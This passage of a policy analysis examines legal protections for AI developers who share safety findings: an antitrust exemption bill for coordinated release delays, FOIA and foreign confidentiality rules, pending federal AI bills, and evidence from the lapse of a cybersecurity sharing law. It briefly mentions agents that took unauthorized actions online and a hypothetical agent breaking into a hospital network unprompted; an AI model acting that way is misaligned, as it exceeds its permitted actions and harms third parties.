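Suppose three developers are each about to publish a model's weights, and their tests show the models can find exploitable flaws in hospital software. They agree to hold back the weights for 60 days so the software's maintainers can write patches. Without the bill, this agreement looks like a limit on output, which a court could treat as illegal per se.

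Under the bill, the developers' notice would identify the three models, the danger to hospitals and the 60-day limit. The bill has no approval process or waiting period, so they could start the delay the same day they sent the notice. It also sets no maximum length for a delay. If the developers decided on day 55 to wait another month, they would be wise to send a new notice, since the first one described a shorter delay.

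Proving an exclusive purpose could be difficult. If the three companies sell access to the same models through their own servers, the delay also protects those sales for two months. That benefit doesn't prove they delayed for profit, but emails in which employees welcomed the extra sales might.

If a startup that had planned to use the free weights sued, the developers would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and exclusively for a security purpose. The bill makes this an affirmative defense, which a defendant usually has to support with evidence. The startup might therefore get to search the developers' internal messages before a judge ruled on the defense. If the defense failed, the developers could owe three times the startup's losses.

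### Secrecy for the notices

The Justice Department would have to withhold the notices from FOIA requesters "without discretion". The bill cites Exemption 3, so it should qualify as an Exemption 3 statute, and the information wouldn't need to be commercial to be withheld. Officials could use a notice only to decide whether to seek an injunction under the bill. They apparently couldn't pass it to the export-control office or use it in a criminal case.

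This is stronger protection than most hazard findings get at CAISI, but it covers only information that companies submit to the antitrust division when they agree with competitors to delay a release. A developer that warned the government and delayed a release on its own wouldn't get it, which is odd if the main aim is to encourage pre-release consultation.

Secrecy also disadvantages outsiders. Under the existing law on joint research, the agencies publish the participants' names. The Schiff–Banks bill has no similar requirement, so customers and rivals might never learn why three models were released late.

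### What the Attorney General could stop

The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction against an agreement that violates antitrust law. The exemption wouldn't block the injunction if the companies failed to prove their good faith and exclusive purpose, or if the Attorney General showed that the agreement was likely to increase AI security risks overall. A long delay might increase those risks by letting foreign developers catch up. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum testified that foreign models were only four to six months behind American ones, according to Just Security.

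The July bill does not make harm to competition a separate reason to block a delay. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), an earlier version that Latta offered in June, would have removed companies' protection if the Attorney General or the FTC determined that they were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The July bill dropped this language and left the FTC out of the process. It also expanded the protection for delays to include the agreements themselves, whereas the June version covered only the exchange of information and assistance to coordinate them. These changes make the exemption more dependable for developers, but they make it harder for officials to stop a sincere agreement that badly harms competition.

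### The gap in the list of banned conduct

Under section 3(d)(1) of the bill, the sharing exemption does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolization, boycotts or exchanges of price information. The section does not mention the delay exemption. The summary from Schiff's office lists price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts and monopolization as conduct that "stays illegal", without noting that the section refers only to the sharing exemption.

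The gap probably matters little for price-fixing, because an agreement on prices is not a way of delaying or limiting AI. It matters more for the other kinds of conduct. If the three developers gave early access to different customers, with one taking the banks and another the hospitals, they could call this a limit on deployment. A court could answer that dividing up customers does not reduce the risk, but it could also infer that Congress left the ban out deliberately.

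The drafters may have chosen not to rule out boycotts because an agreed delay withholds a product from customers, and a plaintiff might describe almost any delay as a boycott. That doesn't explain why the bill also fails to rule out dividing up customers.

### What new federal guidance could do

The antitrust agencies could give developers some reassurance without action by Congress. On February 23, 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC asked for comments on guidance to replace the collaboration guidelines they had withdrawn in 2024. Comments were originally due April 24, though some groups filed in May.

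The agencies appear to have issued no new guidance by early December. In April the White House official Michael Kratsios promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, but according to a Just Security article published after the bill's introduction, the agencies had still published nothing on AI security. The 2014 statement on cyber threats remains in effect because the agencies did not withdraw it when they withdrew the guidelines.

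Companies would know from new guidance when federal officials expect to sue, but like the 2014 statement, it wouldn't bind judges, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. The consumers who sued four AI companies in September could have sued even if the agencies had endorsed the companies' safety talks. A statute would bind the court in such a case, and the bill would also provide a defense under state antitrust laws that don't conflict with federal ones.

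The agencies can easily withdraw guidance, as they did in 2024, but this flexibility is useful when technology changes quickly. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of antitrust experts on agreements to slow AI development. Nearly all the experts opposed a special exemption from Congress, and several preferred guidance, partly because officials can correct it more easily than Congress can rewrite a law.

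Guidance works much better for information sharing than for agreed delays. The agencies can say they won't sue over a shared biology result, but they can't make an illegal output restriction legal. Felstead suggests that new guidelines could explain when a pause would qualify for the rule of reason. That would help somewhat, but developers would still have to show that the pause benefits competition, not just safety.

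### Five comments and the interests behind them

Supporters of lighter regulation were prominent among the commenters. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market advocacy group, sees cooperation between companies as a way to limit the need for "heavy-handed regulation". Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC, wrote *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* for the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group at George Mason University.

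*Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* is from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that worries about antitrust rules blocking useful innovation. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) has similar concerns and argues that the European Union's clearer safe harbors put American companies at a disadvantage.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, has the most direct financial interest. The proposal in its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026) would protect those startups while excluding their most powerful competitors.

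| Group | What it wants to protect | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive Enterprise Institute | Joint work on AI safety and security, including problems such as hallucinations | Agreements on price, output or customers |
| Mercatus (Abbott) | Safety testing, technical standards, joint research and infrastructure | Agreements on price, output or customers, and safety as a pretext |
| ITIF | Groups with up to 20% of a market, some joint research, and exchanges of less sensitive data | No specific proposal on AI safety |
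| ICLE | Groups with up to 20% of a market, or 25% for research, and cyber threat sharing by companies of any size | Agreements that are illegal per se, and sharing of current business information |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Model testing and the sharing of information about security and misuse | Companies with market power in highly concentrated industries |

Safe harbors with market-share limits would do little to protect the leading developers. If OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models again, their combined share of the market for the most capable models could easily exceed 25%, depending on how a court defined that market.

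ITIF would start by restoring an older safe harbor for data that is more than three months old and comes from at least five companies. That wouldn't help a developer that needed to warn a rival about a pathogen this week, though ITIF also wants the agencies to add more flexible rules. Andreessen Horowitz's plan would exclude some of the companies most likely to have dangerous models. Those companies could still share information, but they would have to rely on the ordinary rule of reason.

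These comments offer little support for agreements to delay. Abbott would exclude bare agreements on output from the safe harbors, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute quotes his list of exclusions with approval. Andreessen Horowitz considers exchanges of plans for future output and innovation "highly suspect". The Schiff–Banks bill therefore goes further on delays than several groups that generally want more permissive antitrust law.

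### Could the leaders use it against rivals and open models?

Hanley and Rao call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson, also a skeptic, was giving his personal opinion when he said the companies were asking for regulations that would keep out challengers. Godoy's report of his remarks, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026), doesn't mention the Schiff–Banks bill.

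A simple delay is a poor way to suppress competition, because companies outside the agreement can keep releasing models. If three developers agreed to wait and a fourth published comparable weights on day ten, the three would lose users to it. Customers could still suffer from waiting longer for better products, but the outside companies would probably gain.

The objection is much stronger when the companies control something their rivals need. The delay exemption covers limits on "artificial intelligence" in general, not just on the participants' own models. Read literally, it could protect three large cloud providers that agreed not to host another company's open-weight model. The bill's ban on boycotts wouldn't apply to that agreement because the ban covers only the sharing exemption.

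Open-weight models are especially vulnerable to this kind of agreement. A covered nation could download them too, so the cloud providers could argue, perhaps sincerely, that nearly any powerful open model creates the first risk on the bill's list. The exclusive-purpose test would exclude companies that used safety as an excuse, but not necessarily those whose honest fears matched their commercial interests.

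According to the Just Security article, the bill's safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. The burden of proof is a serious deterrent, since companies with mixed motives would risk triple damages. An excluded developer could also sue, but because the notice is secret, it might have trouble discovering that an agreement existed. Even if it did, a sincere agreement could be legal however much it hurt the developer.

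Congress could answer much of the objection with modest changes. It could restrict the delay exemption to the participants' own models, apply to delays the ban on dividing up customers, and set a time limit that companies could renew with a new notice. It could also require the Justice Department to publish the participants' names once it was safe. These changes would still let the three developers protecting the hospitals delay for 60 days.

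### Where the bill stands

The bill has support from both parties. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), the announcement from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists seven House members who had signed on in addition to the four sponsors. The 14 organizations endorsing the bill included AI safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute, and Google was the only leading AI developer among them.

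The Senate version, S. 5105, went to the Judiciary Committee, according to wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026). Neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill by early December. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

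## How do other governments and pending US bills protect the same information?

Public records laws in New York, the European Union and the United Kingdom are better suited to protecting a biology-risk assessment than FOIA is, because they allow governments to withhold information when its release could endanger people. FOIA allows this mainly for classified and law enforcement records. Under California's SB 53, the state collects only summaries of such assessments, so it has less to release. The three main AI bills in Congress would require testing before release, so developers would lose one of their better arguments for confidentiality, which is that the government needs it to attract volunteers.

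| Law | What it keeps secret | From whom | For how long | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | Incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use, employees' reports | People who request public records | No end date | Safety frameworks, reports on new models, yearly incident statistics |
| New York: RAISE Act and public records law | Trade secrets, information that could endanger someone | People who request public records | As long as the reason for secrecy lasts | Much the same as in California |
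| EU: AI Act and Regulation 1049/2001 | Trade secrets, security interests, investigations | The public, but not other authorities | Normally up to 30 years, longer for commercial interests | A summary of training data, and sometimes one of risks |
| UK: Freedom of Information Act 2000 | Confidences, commercial interests, national security, safety | People who request public records | Mostly no fixed limit | Whatever the AI Security Institute chooses to publish |

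### California

Under California's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, the state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents, which can contain secrets. It also runs a confidential channel for large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

Both kinds of document and employees' reports of safety concerns are exempt from the California Public Records Act, according to the digest in CalMatters' *SB 53*. The exemption is simpler than FOIA's Exemption 4 because nobody has to show that the information is commercial or that releasing it would cause harm.

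California's attorney general or Office of Emergency Services can still send exempt incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Officials must first consider the risk to trade secrets and public safety. If they send a report to a federal agency, FOIA governs the agency's copy and California's exemption doesn't apply to it.

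An alarming test result usually doesn't count as an incident under the state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum notes in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* that several incident categories in those laws require actual harm, such as a death or an injury. The exemption for incident reports therefore protects few hazard findings made before release.

In return for this secrecy, large developers have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, a report that summarizes their risk assessments. They can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to explain each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*.

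A developer could abuse this to hide an embarrassing result. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) criticized a similar rule that OpenAI proposed for federal law. Under that rule, a developer would write its own report and decide what to withhold, on grounds "broad enough to absorb almost anything". The yearly audit would check whether the developer followed its own framework, not whether its redactions were justified. Khan proposes that developers file an unredacted copy with a regulator. That would make redactions easier to check but would also put every developer's most sensitive findings in one office.

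SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the attorney general could take action over a redaction that made a report misleading. But the attorney general would first need a reason to suspect the redaction was misleading.

If the developer in the example with five items is large enough, it has to publish a summary of its biology-risk assessment by the day it releases the weights. It can redact the steps that would help someone make a pathogen. The state doesn't routinely receive the full assessment, so it usually has no copy to release. If the developer did send the full assessment, SB 53's exemption might not apply. Officials could then rely on a general rule that lets them withhold a record when the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

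### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it, and the amended version follows SB 53 closely. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. The version that the legislature first passed would have let officials see safety plans with almost no redactions, so summaries from 2025 can be misleading.

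The state's Freedom of Information Law also helps developers, independently of the RAISE Act. It exempts trade secrets, as well as commercial information whose release would substantially injure a company's competitive position. This standard resembles the test that the US Supreme Court dropped from Exemption 4 in 2019. A company can request this protection when it submits a record, and the agency must then notify the company before releasing the record.

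New York's exemption for records whose disclosure could endanger anyone's life or safety best fits the biology-risk assessment. FOIA's Exemption 7(F) has a similar purpose, but New York's version isn't limited to law enforcement records, and the state's courts have required only a possibility of danger. An official could therefore cite the danger as the reason for withholding the assessment, without having to argue that a competitor would profit from it.

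### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and give regulators documentation on request. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. It exempts many open-source developers from some paperwork, but not those whose models pose systemic risk. The European Commission, whose AI Office supervises these developers, has been able to fine them since August 2026.

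#### What Article 78 promises

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who applies the act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn. It protects trade secrets and source code, and separately mentions public and national security, investigations, legal proceedings and classified information. A hazard finding can therefore qualify for protection even if it isn't commercial information.

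The article also allows officials to request only data that is strictly necessary to assess the risk or use their powers. They must secure the data and delete it once they no longer need it. The phrase on confidentiality in Executive Order 14409 contains no comparable duty to delete.

The exceptions are fairly broad. Authorities can still exchange information, issue warnings and comply with criminal law. The Commission can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have agreed to protect it. The protection for trade secrets also does not apply where the EU's Trade Secrets Directive makes exceptions, which cover journalism and people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. Article 78 does not stop officials from using a developer's information to enforce the AI Act against that developer, which is one of the reasons they collect the information.

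#### When someone asks for the documents

Article 78 doesn't cancel the public's right to request documents. Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents access to documents held by EU institutions, including documents companies sent them. National laws govern access to copies held by national authorities, so protection may vary by country.

Under the regulation, an institution must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security, regardless of any competing public interest. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an "overriding public interest in disclosure".

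A requester can win under the override, though this is uncommon. In 2024 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ordered access to technical standards for toy safety that the Commission had withheld to protect commercial interests. The court reasoned that the standards are part of EU law, and people need to know the law. A developer's test results are not law, so a requester would need a different argument, perhaps that people near a laboratory should know about a danger.

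The court has been less willing to grant companies blanket secrecy. In 2020 it let the European Medicines Agency release study reports that the drug companies PTC Therapeutics and MSD Animal Health had submitted to get their products approved. The companies argued that such reports should be presumed confidential. The court held that the agency did not have to presume this, and that a company must explain specifically how disclosure would harm it. Article 78 gives AI developers a better argument for a presumption because it expressly promises confidentiality, but the medicine cases show that the court may not accept it.

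The closest case about AI concerned iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project that tested automated lie detection for border checks. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, asked the EU's research agency for the project's documents. In 2021 the EU's General Court ruled that the agency could withhold information to protect the participants' commercial interests in the technology they were developing, but that it had wrongly withheld some more general information. The Court of Justice rejected Breyer's appeal in 2023. A court might divide a hazard report similarly, protecting the details of a specific model and releasing a general discussion of the danger.

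Under the EU's Code of Practice, which several American companies have signed as a voluntary way to show compliance, a developer normally gives the AI Office a full report on a model's risks by the time of release. The developer publishes a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and can leave out sensitive details. The biology-risk assessment would go into the full report. If someone requested it, the Commission's safest ground for refusal would be public security. The exceptions to public access normally last up to 30 years, but they can last longer for commercial interests and for certain classified documents. Classifying the assessment might therefore be worthwhile if the pathogen would still be dangerous in 2057.

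### The United Kingdom

Britain's arrangement is the closest to the American one because its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers. The institute is part of a government department, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to its records. Developers' information could fall under several exemptions:

- Section 41 covers information that the government obtained from someone else, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that the person could sue over.
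- Section 43 covers trade secrets, and other information whose release would harm anyone's commercial interests.
- Section 24 covers information that has to stay secret to safeguard national security.
- Section 38 covers information that would endanger anyone's health or safety.

Of these exemptions, only section 41 avoids the act's public interest test, which requires officials to release information unless the reasons for secrecy outweigh those for disclosure. The public interest still matters under section 41, because it is a defense to a claim for breach of confidence. A minister can certify that section 24 applies, which makes the use of that exemption hard to challenge. A separate exemption, also without a public interest test, covers information that came from or relates to the intelligence agencies. It could apply to a finding that the institute discussed with GCHQ, the signals intelligence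 agency.

Section 41 doesn't cover results that the institute's staff produced themselves, which is the same difficulty as in the American case about hearing aids. The difficulty is much less serious in Britain because the other exemptions don't depend on who produced the information. If the institute repeated the developer's biology-risk assessment, officials could withhold both versions under section 24 or 38, and the developer's version under section 41 as well.

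The British government has published memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The US government has been less open about its framework. The memorandums describe broad cooperation, are not legally binding, and contain little about how testers should handle a particular finding. A developer can still have an enforceable right to secrecy, because English law recognizes a duty of confidence even without a contract if the recipient knew, or should have known, that the information was confidential. Even so, a developer should put the terms in writing before giving the institute anything.

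The institute's own reports are probably a bigger source of publicity than information requests. Its August 2026 disclosure about agents that had taken unauthorized actions online named the companies whose models it had tested. A developer concerned about publicity should negotiate advance notice and a chance to ask for redactions. A veto would make the institute's findings much less credible, so the developer shouldn't expect one.

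### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals for regulating frontier AI were under consideration in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so a developer in California would still have to comply with SB 53. The bills differ over who would do the testing, which affects confidentiality.

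#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Private "independent verification organizations", licensed by the government, would assess developers. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was working on the bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte in July and has since revised it, so the July wording shows the approach but may not match the current terms.

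The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the regulator to set up a secure way to submit assessment reports and a process for protecting trade secrets. State attorneys general could opt in to receive certain reports over a secure connection. These provisions would reduce leaks, but anyone could still request a report after it arrives, and an agency's rules can't create a new Exemption 3 statute.

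In return, the public would get audit reports and a transparency report on each new model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), developers could redact the transparency reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and the mechanisms that prevent risks, among other things. The bill also called for standards for how developers justify redactions, which would partly address Khan's criticism.

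Under the July text, the biology-risk assessment would matter if it showed a foreseeable and material risk that the model would contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in one incident, by giving help with a weapon that isn't publicly available. The developer would publish a redacted account. Only a "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a verification organization to do an assessment.

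Industry groups worry about these private assessors. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a trade group, said the auditing and data-sharing rules in an earlier draft "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action replied that going without the assessors would be riskier.

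Hedger's concern about leaks is reasonable, because each assessor adds people who could copy a file. But using private assessors can also keep information out of reach of FOIA requests. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that a private research group's data were not agency records because the government had never obtained them, even though it had paid for the research and had a right to obtain the data. By the same reasoning, the public couldn't use FOIA to get an assessor's raw test results unless the regulator had collected them.

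#### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, as Targeted News Service reported. The bill would also use private assessors, but it would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a licensing system.

Licensing would help developers show that a hazard finding is commercial, which is the hardest part of Exemption 4. If a developer had to submit its biology-risk assessment to get a license, the assessment would be almost exactly comparable to the safety data on medical devices. The developer could also show commercial harm more easily, because a rival might use the assessment to prepare its own application.

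But the critical infrastructure law wouldn't protect that submission, because it excludes information that a company submits as a basis for a licensing decision.

#### The SAFE AI Act

The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which two House Democrats and one Republican released on December 2, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would test models before the companies deployed them, even internally, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Most of the bill would take effect after 18 months, but the secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models.

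If government evaluators ran the biology tests themselves, the hearing-aid problem would arise again under Exemption 4, although officials could classify the results fairly easily. Where the evaluators kept their notes would also matter, because FOIA covers records that an agency controls and has either created or obtained.

Hashim and colleagues say the draft's liability rule would hold developers responsible for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The rule would clearly apply if an agent broke into a hospital's network without being told to. It is less clear that it would apply if a criminal deliberately used a model to make a pathogen, because the model would have done what its user intended. The developer might then face only an ordinary negligence claim.

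If the new liability doesn't depend on fault, hazard findings would also matter less in lawsuits over rogue agents. The hospital wouldn't have to prove what the developer knew, except perhaps to get punitive damages.

In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promise "strong government oversight and due process" and civil penalties for violations. Neither their announcement nor Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three bills mentions confidentiality, which is surprising given how much the bills would require developers to reveal.

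### What a duty to submit changes

A voluntary program has to offer developers an incentive to take part, and confidentiality is one of the easiest to provide. A government that can order developers to submit their findings doesn't need to offer it. A duty to submit also weakens the argument that disclosing a biology-risk assessment would discourage other developers from cooperating, because they would have to cooperate anyway. An agency that relied on Exemption 4 would therefore need to put more weight on competitive harm.

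Developers could argue that compelled reports also need protection, because it is easier to require a report than to ensure that it is frank. An engineer who expects a plaintiff's lawyer to read an assessment may write it vaguely, and a company may avoid running a test if it would have to submit the result. Mandatory government testing would reduce this problem because officials would choose the tests, but they would still need the developer's help to choose them well.

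Congress accepted a version of this argument in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. The act requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks, and it exempts the reports from FOIA, preserves privilege and limits how regulators can use them. Plaintiffs can't obtain the reports in lawsuits or use them as evidence, although they can still demand a company's underlying records. The reporting duty has been slow to start, and Khan noted in June 2026 that the government still hadn't settled which incidents operators must report. But the act's protections for required reports are stronger than those developers now get for most hazard findings they volunteer to CAISI, and any of the three bills could copy these protections.

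A duty to disclose could also help a developer preserve privilege. The Ninth Circuit's decision about the Superman documents concerned a voluntary disclosure, and the court acknowledged that a compelled disclosure doesn't automatically waive privilege. A developer that had to submit its lawyers' analysis would have a fair chance of keeping it from plaintiffs if it objected and submitted the analysis under protest.

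The Constitution sets a minimum for what a mandatory disclosure law must offer companies in return, at least for trade secrets. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to reveal the ingredients of each brand and let the state publish them. The court held that this would take the companies' trade secrets without compensation. In *Monsanto*, however, the Supreme Court held that a company could be made to give up secrecy in exchange for permission to sell a pesticide. The Court declined to extend that reasoning to raisins in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), because selling raisins isn't a special government benefit.

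Courts would have to decide whether a powerful AI model is more like a dangerous product, such as a pesticide, or an ordinary one, such as raisins. The pesticide is the better comparison, because Congress would presumably require a license out of concern that such models are dangerous. A developer would then have little claim to compensation if the law had warned that officials might publish what it submitted. Developers would do better to ask for a confidentiality clause while Congress is still writing the bill.

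## Do weak protections keep developers away?

Weak legal protection probably makes companies share information more slowly and selectively, but it has not kept the leading AI developers away from pre-release consultation. They joined without any new law to protect them, for strong reasons that had little to do with confidentiality. Smaller, foreign and open-weight developers have fewer of those reasons, so better protection might matter more to them. The evidence is thin, and much of it comes from groups that want more protection.

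### When does it pay to take part?

According to the deterrence argument, a developer takes part only if it expects the benefits to exceed the added costs of disclosure, liability and delay:

B > (p × D) + (q × L) + T

B is the value of taking part, which includes free testing by experts and the goodwill of officials. D is what the developer would lose if its secrets leaked, and p is the amount by which consultation raises the chance of a leak. L is the cost of a lawsuit or penalty, and q is the amount by which consultation raises the chance of one. T is the cost of delay and staff time.

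Plaintiffs can demand a developer's own test results even if the developer never shares them with a government. Only the risk added by sharing counts, so q may be smaller than it first appears. But the developer acts on its lawyers' estimate of the risks, which may be too high.

Suppose a hypothetical developer values consultation at $10 million. It believes that taking part would add a 1% chance of a leak that would cost $300 million and a 2% chance of a lawsuit that would cost $100 million, so its expected legal costs are $5 million. If delay costs $4 million, it takes part. If delay costs $8 million, it stays out, but a law that removed the legal risks would bring it in. If delay costs $12 million, it stays out even with perfect legal protection.

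A developer also decides how much to share after it signs an agreement. It could send officials a two-page summary instead of its full biology-risk assessment. Weak protections can therefore deter a good deal of sharing that a list of signatories would not show.

### What companies say

In November 2026, 35 business groups sent Congress a letter asking it to renew CISA 2015. They argued that the speed at which defenders share information "depends on the legal certainty CISA 2015 provides". Starks reported that the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, led the letter and that groups for aviation, telecommunications and technology companies signed it.

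The letter is weak evidence of what companies would do without CISA 2015. The law gives the groups' members legal benefits without requiring them to share anything, so they would want to keep those benefits even if they planned to go on sharing without them.

The claims about antitrust are more specific. According to Just Security, employees of some leading developers often say in off-the-record discussions that their companies' lawyers are a central reason they don't collaborate more on safety. Outsiders can't check how many people said this, or which projects the lawyers stopped. It is also easier to blame lawyers than to admit that a company doesn't want to help a rival, and the article acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may play a part.

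The article also quotes the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, which predicted in 2024 that without guidance or a safe harbor, lawyers at leading companies would be unlikely to allow "any significant cooperation or communication between rank and file employees". The prediction was too pessimistic. The antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines later that year, but OpenAI and Anthropic still tested each other's models in 2025, and members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share hazard findings.

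Chris Meserole testified that the forum's members had discussed how to identify distillation but not how to counter it. His testimony is better evidence because it is public and concerns a specific limit on what they discussed. Their discussions stopped roughly where the legal risk rises, as expected if weak protections deter companies. Commercial interests could also explain some of this, since countering distillation may mean turning away paying customers.

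These accounts all concern rivals talking to each other. A developer that consults only the government faces little antitrust risk, so the accounts provide little evidence about whether it would show officials an unreleased model.

### What happened when CISA 2015 lapsed

Trade groups had warned that companies would share less if the law expired. In SIFMA's *Industry Groups Call on Congress to Renew Critical Cybersecurity Law* (2025), 13 associations said a lapse would make it harder for government and business to coordinate during cyberattacks. The law then lapsed for six weeks in the fall of 2025.

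Sharing slowed but did not collapse, according to CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026). Its evidence comes mainly from two industry representatives. The chief security officer of Health-ISAC, a nonprofit through which health organizations exchange threat information, reported that companies were less willing to share with the federal government and that less information seemed to be coming back. A representative of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, reported that companies were involving lawyers more before they shared anything.

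CNAS does not say how many reports companies shared before and during the lapse, so the size of the slowdown is unknown. Part of the Business Software Alliance's account also began as a forecast. Two weeks into the lapse, its policy director, Henry Young, said that the return of the lawyers "is going to slow down information sharing" (Sabin, 2025, *BSA Warns Legal Hurdles Threaten Cyber Info Sharing*).

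The timing makes it even harder to blame the missing legal protection, because the government shut down on the day the law lapsed. Nearly 65% of the staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were presumably on furlough, according to Health-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2025), and the administration announced further cuts that seem to have fallen mainly on two divisions, including the one that works with outside organizations. Furloughs could easily explain why the government shared less information. They could also explain some of the companies' reluctance, because companies have less reason to send a warning when fewer staff are there to act on it.

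Companies also had reasons to carry on as usual. A bill to renew the law retroactively was already before the Senate, so they could hope for protection later. Many also had older arrangements. Two weeks before the lapse, Weiss (2025) wrote in *A Looming Deadline* that Health-ISAC's members would keep sharing with one another whatever Congress did. eSecurity Planet reported in *CISA 2015 Lapse Leaves US Cybersecurity Exposed* that organizations with sharing agreements from before 2015 might see little disruption, while industries that had relied heavily on the law might be constrained.

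New sharing relationships were more vulnerable. Ari Schwartz, a cybersecurity specialist at the law firm Venable, expected lawyers to become more involved and sharing to slow, "particularly new sharing agreements" (Engadget, *Congress let a key cybersecurity law expire this week*, 2025). Before 2015, he said, sharing groups often spent months, and occasionally years, debating antitrust and privacy terms (Friedman, *Cybersecurity Coalition emphasizes info-sharing process enhanced by CISA 2015*, 2025). Schwartz leads a coalition that supports the law, but his point is plausible. It also applies to AI developers, because most of them have only recently begun showing unreleased models to the government and have few old agreements to rely on.

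The second lapse, in early 2026, is no help. It lasted about four days and began on a Saturday.

### Sharing also fell while the law was in force

The government does have figures for its Automated Indicator Sharing program. In 2024 the Homeland Security inspector general reported that participation had fallen from 304 organizations in 2020 to 135 in 2022, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues*. A year later, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) extended the figures to 2024. (In both titles, CISA is the agency rather than the law.)

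| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

CISA 2015 protected participants throughout this period, so a loss of legal protection can't explain the decline. The volumes depended heavily on a few participants. In 2022 a federal agency that had shared about 9 million items stopped taking part. In March 2024 a private cybersecurity platform joined and supplied 89% of that year's public collection.

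The inspector general blamed the fall in participation partly on poor outreach. But only 10 of the 135 participants contacted for the 2025 review responded. All ten were private organizations, and those interviewed found the program useful. Organizations that had left might have been less positive and might have helped explain why they left.

The Internet Governance Project's *Don't Renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2026) argues that Congress should let CISA 2015 expire because companies have abandoned a poor government program for industry groups and commercial services that give them information they can use. The criticism of the program is good, but it is a weak reason to end the law, which also protects companies that share with each other through those industry groups. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's group, says that sharing has grown substantially since 2015 and that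 counting indicators is the wrong way to judge it. IT-ISAC has an interest in the law, but its objection to counting is reasonable, since one report of a serious flaw can be worth more than a long list of suspicious internet addresses.

The program's history shows that legal protection isn't enough to make companies share information. They also need a recipient who does something useful with it. But the history doesn't show that protection is unnecessary. The DHS Office of Inspector General reported that officials at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency expected the volume of shared information would probably fall if the law expired.

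### What AI developers have done

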